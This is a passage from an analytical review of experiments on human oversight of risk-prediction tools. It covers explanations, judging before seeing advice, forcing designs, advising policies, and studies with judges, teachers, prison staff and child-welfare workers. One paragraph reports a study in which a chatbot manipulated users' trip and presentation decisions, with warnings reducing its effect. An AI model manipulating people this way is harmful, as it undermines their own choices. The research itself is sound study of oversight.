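The last result contrasts with the rearrest experiments, in which paying people for accuracy did not help them catch mistakes. People can solve a maze by working harder at it, but they can't find out whether a defendant will be arrested by spending longer on his profile.

The maze explanations were also unusually helpful because the researchers designed them to make every mistake visible. Real explanations often look reasonable even when the prediction is wrong. Older age, for example, is a sensible reason to predict a low risk, but some older defendants reoffend. If a real AI model highlighted a valid-looking route to the wrong exit, the route would make its mistake more convincing.

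### Can anyone verify a risk prediction?

These results fit the argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people make a decision only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer is not enough, because the AI may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental results and asked whether people with an AI and an explanation did better than either people alone or the AI alone.

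| | Results | Better than people or AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation let people verify the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score without an explanation also did better than people or the AI alone, so the explanation may have added nothing. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. The failures included three results on predicting recidivism and both of Green and Chen's tasks.

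The perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Beating both people and the AI is also a demanding test, which an explanation could fail while still preventing some mistakes. Still, the rule explains why the same kind of explanation can work in one task and fail in another. Highlighted text from a trusted source can show where Einstein was born, but a few highlighted enthusiastic phrases cannot show whether a film review is positive overall, because the rest may be negative.

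Written reasons follow the same pattern. They helped people answer trivia questions but not predict stock prices. A language model can write a fluent justification for a risk score, but the justification would not make the prediction easier to verify and could make people more willing to accept it. In Benk and Miller's word task, adding an explanation to a recommendation shifted people's response bias further without making them more accurate.

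People may not use an explanation well even when they can verify the answer. In the dot-counting experiment by Biermann and colleagues, which had a correct answer, explaining the algorithm's method made people rely on the algorithm less but did not improve their guesses. An explanation can show people that a method is flawed without telling them the right number.

A person judging a risk prediction cannot check it against the outcome, which has not happened yet. A list of factors or a counterfactual can show that a tool gave a defendant a 60% chance of being arrested again because of his age and four earlier arrests. To check whether 60% is right, a person would need to know how often people like him are arrested again.

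Similar cases come closest to providing this because they include outcomes, but a handful is not enough. Suppose a tool predicts a 60% risk of rearrest for a defendant whose true risk is 40%, and the screen shows ten past defendants whose true risk was also 40%. About one time in six, at least six of the ten will have been rearrested, which would seem to confirm the wrong prediction. A hundred cases would almost never mislead people this badly. However, if the tool was trained on the same records, the cases will usually match its predictions, and any bias in those records will affect both.

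Explanations could still help people find mistakes in a tool's input data. A judge who reads that four earlier arrests raised the score can check the number against the court file, and a defence lawyer can point out that one of those arrests was of someone else with the same name. The experiments on risk scores did not test this, because the profiles shown to participants came from the same records the tool used.

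## Does it help to change when advice is given?

Accuracy figures, warnings and explanations add information to a tool's prediction. Researchers have also left the prediction unchanged and varied when or whether people see it. The best-known proposal is to ask people for their own judgment first. They have to read the case before they can rely on the tool's number, and the number cannot anchor their first estimate.

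### Judging first

In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, participants scored best when they answered once before seeing the tool's percentage and again afterward. The table compares this Update condition with two others, one in which participants had no tool and one in which they saw the profile and percentage together.

| Average prediction score | No tool | Profile and percentage together | Update: first estimate | Update: final answer |
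|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.782 |
| Loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.813 |

The advantage of the final answers over the simpler display is small. Green and Chen calculate that a tool about 1% more accurate would have had the same effect. The differences are significant (p = 0.041 for defendants and 0.019 for loans), but the tests appear to treat all 40 answers from one person as independent, which overstates the certainty. But the same advantage appeared in both tasks, with separate groups of people. Update also had the smallest racial gaps.

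Making their own judgment before seeing the tool's advice did not make participants better at evaluating the tool. How closely they followed the tool was unrelated to how well it performed in each case, and participants who had seen it perform better rated it as less accurate.

About 70% of Update's total improvement for defendants, and 75% for loans, came from participants' first estimates, which they made from the profile alone. Green and Chen conclude that participants had learned from the predictions they saw in earlier cases. First estimates improved sharply after the first case for loans and gradually over the 40 cases for defendants.

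Participants may have learned what a sensible percentage looks like rather than how to tell risky defendants from safe ones. Their first estimates still scored worse than answering 30% for every defendant would have. In the later experiment by Noti and Chen, people without advice gave a defendant a 0% risk in 10.5% of cases. The tool never predicted 0%, and people who saw its percentage every time gave that answer in only about 2% of cases. Avoiding extreme answers raises the average score, but it also makes people's estimates more like the tool's, which leaves them with less independent judgment for checking it.

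### Answers already filled in

Green and Chen's Default condition did the reverse, with the tool's percentage already selected on the answer form before participants answered. Some courts similarly treat a tool's prediction as the default answer and require judges to justify any departure. Participants in the Default condition did better than people with no tool, but not significantly better or worse than those who saw the percentage without a pre-filled answer. They did not rely on the tool more when it performed better. For loans, more confident participants did worse, and those who rated the tool as more accurate had seen it perform worse.

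A pre-filled answer therefore neither helped people correct errors nor measurably increased the harm from them. But participants could change the answer with one click and gave no reasons, so the experiment did not test what happens when a judge has to give written reasons for an override.

### Making people think before they see advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of slowing people down, including having them make their own judgement before seeing the advice. They argue that people rarely evaluate each piece of advice and instead follow a general rule, such as "this AI is usually right". Doctors interrupt this kind of habit with what the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

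In one experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Some workers saw its advice at once. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

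| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, workers still did much worse than those without AI, and accuracy across all meals hardly changed. Judging from the averages, the designs raised the share of wrong suggestions that workers rejected from 36% to 52%, and the share of right suggestions they rejected from about 28% to 33%. Workers became more selective, rejecting wrong suggestions at about 1.6 times the rate of right ones, but they would have needed a ratio above three to beat an AI that is right 75% of the time.

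Workers found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole task right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11% with these designs. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate more friction than consumers do, but the experiment did not test this.

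A worker who looked carefully at the photograph could notice an ingredient the AI had missed, but thinking longer about a defendant's profile doesn't reveal whether the risk prediction is wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports a test of a forcing design in which 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a manipulative chatbot. A dismissible warning, shown at the moment of manipulation, cut the share of decisions that matched what the chatbot was promoting from 72% to 54%. When people had to write a response to the warning before continuing, the share was 63%, not significantly different from either figure. With only 30 people in each group, the study can't show that requiring a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no sign that the extra effort helped.

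### Giving advice only when it seems likely to help

Noti and Chen went further and used software to control whether people saw the tool's prediction at all. They started from Green and Chen's Update data, in which the participant's first estimate was closer to the outcome than the tool's prediction was in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, the participant's answer got worse after they saw the prediction. If the software could identify these cases, it could withhold the advice.

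The researchers trained an *advising policy* on 6,250 predictions by 250 people who had judged defendants without a tool in 2018. For each prediction, the policy received the facts about the defendant (without race or gender), the person's estimate and the tool's percentage. The researchers labelled the prediction "advise" if the tool had been closer to the outcome than the person, as it had in 33% of cases, and "do not advise" otherwise. The policy was a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees. To give it more examples, they added copies of the defendants with slightly different ages and simulated further human estimates. They set the cutoff for advising so that the policy would advise as often as the tool had been closer.

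In the experiment, 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 50 defendants, drawn from the same 300 that Green and Chen had used in 2019. All of them gave their own estimate first. What happened next depended on their group:

- *No Advice*: they moved on to the next defendant.
- *Update*: they always saw the tool's percentage.
- *Random*: they had a 30% chance of seeing it, unless their estimate already matched it.
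- *Learned*: they saw it when the policy predicted that it would help.
- *Omniscient*: they saw it exactly when it was closer to the real outcome, which the software looked up.

The error rates in the next table use the same 30% cutoff as Noti and Chen's racial comparison.

| | Prediction score | Influence of advice when shown | False positive rate | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Advice | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
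| Random | 0.755 | 0.77 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Update | 0.770 | 0.32 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned | 0.781 | 0.81 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Omniscient | 0.825 | 0.79 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The tool alone scored about 0.80. The learned policy gave advice in 37% of cases and did significantly better than constant or random advice. Judged by the outcome, it was right about whether to advise 74% of the time, compared with 42% for always advising. People in the Learned group needed less advice as the session went on, because their first estimates more often matched or beat the tool's.

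Participants followed advice much more closely when they received it only sometimes. Noti and Chen call this a *scarcity effect*. They also found that, within the Random group, people who received less advice followed it more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software showed no advice when a person's estimate matched the tool's, so people who already tended to agree with the tool would also have received less advice. The wording may also have mattered in the Learned group, where participants read that their "current prediction is likely to have high error". But participants in the Random group, who saw a neutral message, followed the advice almost as closely.

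### What the policy probably learned

The policy's training counted whichever forecast was closer to the outcome as the better one. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%, as the tool predicts. Such defendants keep to the terms of release seven times in ten, so a person who says 20% will be closer to the outcome than the tool that often, and a person who says 40% will be further from it just as often. The policy would therefore learn to withhold the tool's prediction from the first person and show it to the second, although both are ten percentage points off.

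Whenever the risk is below 50%, the lower of two forecasts is also usually closer to the outcome. A crude rule could therefore show the tool's prediction only when it is lower than the person's estimate. By Noti and Chen's measure, that rule makes the right choice for every defendant who kept to the terms of release, or 68% of the sample. It is also right whenever the person and the tool agree. If they agreed in 30% of cases, as in the 2019 Update data, the rule's accuracy would be about 77%. The learned policy's 74% accuracy is therefore not good evidence that it could identify who needed help.

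The error rates fit this explanation. Per 1,000 defendants, the learned policy would wrongly flag about 100 fewer people than Update but miss about 31 more violations. A court might welcome that trade-off, but it reflects a judgment about which mistakes matter more, and that judgment may have come from how the researchers labelled their training data.

Whether the Learned group did better than the tool also depends on the measure. By the usual prediction score, the group did slightly worse than the tool and the same as someone answering 30% every time. Noti and Chen also report a *linear score*, which is one minus the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome. On that score the group beat the tool by 0.62 to 0.60. But people can expect a better linear score if they give more extreme percentages than they believe. Answering 0% for every defendant would have scored about 0.68,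 higher than any group in the experiment.

The Omniscient group's high score, which Noti and Chen treat as an upper bound for a better policy, is not a realistic target either, because the group's messages revealed the outcome. The prediction appeared only when it was closer to what had happened than the participant's own estimate, so a prediction below that estimate meant that the defendant had kept to the terms of release. No policy could select predictions this way in a real decision, because the outcome would not yet be known.

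### Who checks whom

Human oversight normally means that a person looks for the tool's mistakes. Noti and Chen give that job to software because people do it badly. The software compares the person's estimate with the tool's to decide whether the person needs correcting. When it withholds the advice, the person cannot object to the tool's prediction or learn from it, and may take the lack of advice as approval of their own estimate.

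People can still reject the advice they are shown, but participants in the Learned group adopted the tool's exact figure 74% of the time. In about a third of the cases where they saw advice, the tool's prediction was no closer to the outcome than their own. Their results therefore depended heavily on the policy that decides when to show advice, so somebody would also have to check that policy. This check would require outcomes for many defendants, and courts have outcomes only for the defendants they release.

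### Better averages, fewer errors caught

A first answer might also make people stick to their own mistakes. In the ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* pools, people who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time. However, this figure does not establish that answering first caused them to reject the advice. Everyone in Noti and Chen's experiment answered first, yet the tool's influence ranged from 0.32 to 0.81. In Fogliato and colleagues' rearrest study, participants' final answers were closer to the tool's when they had answered first.

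*Beyond AI advice* proposes a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person, who does not see the AI's advice, settles any disagreement. This method was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, but it also accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. At those rates, the method would accept about 78 more correct AI answers per 1,000 cases and reject about 43 fewer wrong ones.

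For rearrest predictions, even the improved average may not beat the tool. If each person is right in a share *h* of cases, the tool is right in a share *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the three together are right in a share

*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*a*

of cases. With the figures from Fogliato and colleagues' study, 57% for people and 66% for the tool, this comes to 65%. Laypeople tend to make the same mistakes as one another and as the tool, so the real figure would probably be lower. A court would also have to pay for the second opinion, which the ten datasets required in 22% to 49% of cases.

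## Do the results hold for professionals and real decisions?

Researchers disagree about how well these results apply to professionals because the experiments differ from professional work. Lay participants typically read a few lines about a stranger and answer within seconds, while judges and loan officers have training, fuller files and some responsibility for the outcome.

### The case against generalising

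Lurie and Mulligan (2020), in *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, object to experiments that use online workers as stand-ins for judges, citing those by Green and Chen, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, and Vaccaro and Waldo. They argue that these designs often reproduce the risk tool carefully but leave out the education, professional identity and workplace of the person using it. The worker reads a few sentences instead of reviewing a case file and holding a hearing, and never has to defend the answer to a lawyer or an appeal court.

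They also object that participants usually predict rearrest, while a judge makes a legal decision in which risk is only one consideration. In Virginia, for example, judges are consistently lenient towards defendants aged 23 or younger, although youth is a strong predictor of rearrest. This leniency would count as a mistake in an experiment that scores predictions, but the judges may think that young people deserve less blame. Lurie and Mulligan add an ethical objection, comparing the use of online workers to drug trials that recruited only men because including women was more complicated.

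In a 1975 study of bail, factors such as a criminal record influenced judges when they read short written cases, but in court the same judges almost always followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Since the participants were real judges, experiments that use written cases may not reflect real decisions, even when they recruit professionals instead of online workers. The study doesn't suggest that professionals resist advice, although prosecutors may have recommended what they expected the judge to order anyway.

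### What lay experiments can still test

Laws on human oversight assume that people in general can recognise a bad prediction, and experiments with laypeople test that assumption. If attentive adults mostly can't do it from the facts in a profile, a judge who can must be relying on something else, such as training, experience or information the participants lacked. A court can check whether its judges have these advantages instead of assuming they can spot bad predictions.

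This reply is weaker for findings that depend on motives, since a few cents per answer is a poor substitute for a judge's responsibilities. It also doesn't show that professionals fail in the same way as laypeople. Lurie and Mulligan accept that judges are prone to cognitive biases, but point to evidence that judges' decisions differ from other people's in ways connected to their training. Researchers therefore have to test each lay finding separately with professionals, and they have tested some much more than others.

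| Finding in lay experiments | Professionals tested | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number, even a wrong one | Teachers, judges | Signs of it in both, but they correct some errors |
| Uneven use of advice across groups | Judges, personnel and bank staff, child-welfare workers | Mixed |
| A shift in decision criteria | Judges | Signs of a shift, but hard to separate from changes in estimated risk |
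| Poor assessment of the tool and of oneself | No direct test in the studies below | Unknown |

### Prison professionals with a risk tool

The closest match to the lay experiments comes from Catalonia, where prison staff use the RisCanvi tool to assess the risk of violent reoffending. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, 2024) built a statistical version of RisCanvi and gave the same task to 541 online workers and 68 students and professionals. The second group included data scientists, criminology students and professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department.

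Participants saw 23 facts about each prisoner, such as history of violence and response to treatment. After three practice cases with known outcomes, they estimated the risk in 11 more. Most then saw the tool's estimate and could revise their own. The table shows how well they ranked the prisoners, measured by AUC, before and after seeing the tool's estimate. It leaves out the four criminology students and the first round of online workers, whose cases were slightly different. The tool's own AUC on these cases was 0.75.

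| Participants | Percentage scale: before | After | Relative scale (0–10): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Online workers, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Data science students (14) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Data science professionals (11) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Justice professionals, first group (25) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
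| Justice professionals, second group (14) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Portela and colleagues conclude that the students and professionals outperformed the online workers, and that researchers should not treat the two groups as interchangeable. But the justice professionals had little or no advantage before they saw the tool. Their first estimates scored between 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for online workers in the same conditions and 0.65 for online workers who never saw the tool. Much of the students and professionals' initial advantage came from the data scientists and the four criminology students.

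The professionals did better afterwards partly because they used the tool more. Domain experts, who included the criminology students, revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for online workers and 13% for data scientists. In contrast, research cited by Lurie and Mulligan found that professionals took less advice than other people, especially from machines. The experts may have used the tool more because some of them believed it was RisCanvi, an algorithm they knew from work, although the instructions said otherwise.

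One group of professionals ended with an AUC of 0.77, slightly above the tool's. This result is uncertain because only three of the 11 prisoners had reoffended, so each AUC is based on just 24 pairs of prisoners. In the second group, the six professionals who used the same scale ended with an AUC of 0.70. Participants also showed little sign of adjusting their reliance to the quality of the advice. How far they revised their estimates depended less on whether the tool had been right than on whether the case came early or late in the session.

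### Correcting a number that is plainly wrong

Researchers can test anchoring more cleanly when the right answer is known. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. The mark should have been 8 in the "harsh" version, which had four correct answers, and 2 in the "lenient" version, which had one. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had.

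A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been three points off. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the correct mark.

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (should be 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (should be 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The teachers corrected roughly half of the error when the suggested mark was too harsh and rather less when it was too lenient, although they only had to count correct answers. Goulas and colleagues describe this as strong anchoring. But every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Some teachers might have given a weak student more than 2 points even without a suggested mark. Several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when grading.

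The effect of the label is more certain, because the researchers assigned it at random. Teachers left more of a harsh error in place when they thought it came from an AI. The simple averages differ by 14%, and Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks. Deference to AI was clearest among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology, but comparisons between subgroups are less reliable than the main result.

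Real judges have shown a similar asymmetry. In Maryland, people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reports that an earlier study of these mistakes found that judges gave more lenient sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. This is weak evidence that judges could tell which recommendations were wrong, because someone with a general preference for leniency would do the same without recognising any errors.

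### Advice and unequal treatment

The largest experiment with professionals tested whether they would resist an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times.

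The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had done well. A third of participants had no help, a third had a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The instructions included a warning that relying on the generic AI could lead to discrimination.

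Participants followed the two systems equally, but neither closely. Even when the AI graded an applicant two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without an AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, participants favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The warning did not make professionals rely less on the discriminatory AI, much as the *Loomis* warnings had failed to change laypeople's bail decisions. But the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' tests (about 92%, compared with 85%), so participants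 who cared mainly about their earnings had little reason to resist it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests above their own view of fairness.

This experiment shows that professionals can adopt an AI's bias, but it does not show whether they are prone to disparate interactions. The clearest test of this with judges concerned class rather than race. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) asked 340 judges to sentence a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, which described the man as either relatively poor or relatively affluent and either included or omitted risk information. The risk information was the same for both men. The table gives the chance of a jail or prison sentence,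 as reported in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

| | Without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The average rate for the two defendants was about 53% in both versions, so the overall rate alone would have shown no effect, but the gap between the rich and poor defendants shifted by 30 points. With about 85 judges per version, the margin of error for that shift is roughly ±21 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

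Skeem and colleagues chose a borderline case to give judges as much discretion as possible, and they warn that the effect would probably be weaker in court, where judges have more material and meet the people involved. The result also comes from a single type of offence.

Racial disparities can arise even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. After Kentucky changed its bail policy, judges in counties with a larger white population followed the tool's recommendations more often, according to research by Albright that Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova summarise. An online experiment that assigns defendants to participants at random would not detect this kind of disparity.

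### Do judges' priorities change?

Skeem and colleagues suggest that risk information changed how the judges interpreted poverty. A hard life may have made the poorer man seem less to blame when judges had no risk information, but more likely to offend again when they did. This resembles the shift in decision criteria that Green and Chen reported among laypeople, although we can't tell from the sentences alone whether the judges' estimates of risk changed instead.

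In another experiment with judges, the effect was smaller. Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, analysed the answers of 139 judges who read about a teenager guilty of theft. The case described either a few risk factors or many, and some judges also saw a rating from a risk tool. The rating did not significantly change where judges would place the teenager or how much they blamed him. When the case described many risk factors, however, the rating led judges to recommend more intensive programmes and to agree more with one another. Only 28 judges saw that case with a rating and 45 without one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on placement.

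*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* reports that Virginia judges sentenced young offenders relatively more harshly after the state introduced risk scores, and attributes the change to the weight the scores give to youth. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that if judges had followed the tool consistently, the largest change would have been a further rise in the relative incarceration rate of defendants under 23. The judges therefore gave risk more weight than before but still treated youth as a reason for leniency. Again, some may have changed their minds about how risky young offenders are.

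### The missing test of self-assessment

Green and Chen found that laypeople's confidence and their ratings of the tool were poor guides to accuracy. None of these experiments with professionals directly tests whether the same is true for them. Portela and colleagues asked about confidence, and online workers reported slightly more than the students and professionals did (about 3.9 out of 5 in the second round, compared with 3.5), but that difference doesn't show whether the most confident professionals were the most accurate.

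There is reason to expect the same problem among professionals. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed personnel and bank staff, who complained that they couldn't judge how their decisions had turned out because they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. A court could test how well its judges assess themselves by asking them to record their confidence in a series of risk estimates, then comparing it with what the released defendants later did.

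### What child-welfare workers had that participants lacked

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged the riskiest cases, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those.

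A technical fault then gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros instead of the real figures. Of the 2,849 reports that should have been flagged, 1,958 were not. Workers still investigated these at about the same rate as the reports that were correctly flagged. The fault also wrongly flagged 41 reports. Workers seemed to investigate these more often than similar unflagged reports, which may be a sign of overreliance, but there were too few to be sure.

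The workers had advantages over laboratory participants. They had information from the call, which the tool did not use. They could open the county's records, which still showed the correct figures when the tool had received zeros. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records. Weighing this other evidence could lead them to the right decision even if they did not notice that a score was wrong.

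Fogliato and colleagues warn that the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports scored too low seem to have involved greater danger than other reports with the same correct score, so workers who relied mainly on the call would appear to be correcting the tool. Most errors were also small, with only about 10% of scores off by more than five points. The errors came from bad data, which someone with the right records can check, rather than from a model that predicted poorly from correct data.

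The workers' discretion also limited racial disparities. They investigated 62% of reports involving black children and 53% of other reports, a nine-point gap that was the same as before the tool was introduced. Selecting the same number of reports by score alone would have produced a 15-point gap. The researchers found no sign that workers followed the scores differently for black children.

Judges also have information that risk tools lack, but it is not always useful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, distinguish relevant facts unavailable to a tool, such as signs of remorse, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. They review the evidence and find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. There is little evidence on when those overrides improve decisions.

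Professionals can also influence a score before anyone sees it. In RisCanvi, staff rate each prisoner on 43 items. Some of the Catalan experts told Portela and colleagues that they sometimes offset a high rating on one item with a lower rating on another, so that the final score matches their own view. This lets them account for things the tool would otherwise miss. But the score then partly reflects their opinion, and a judge who reads both the score and the opinion may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.
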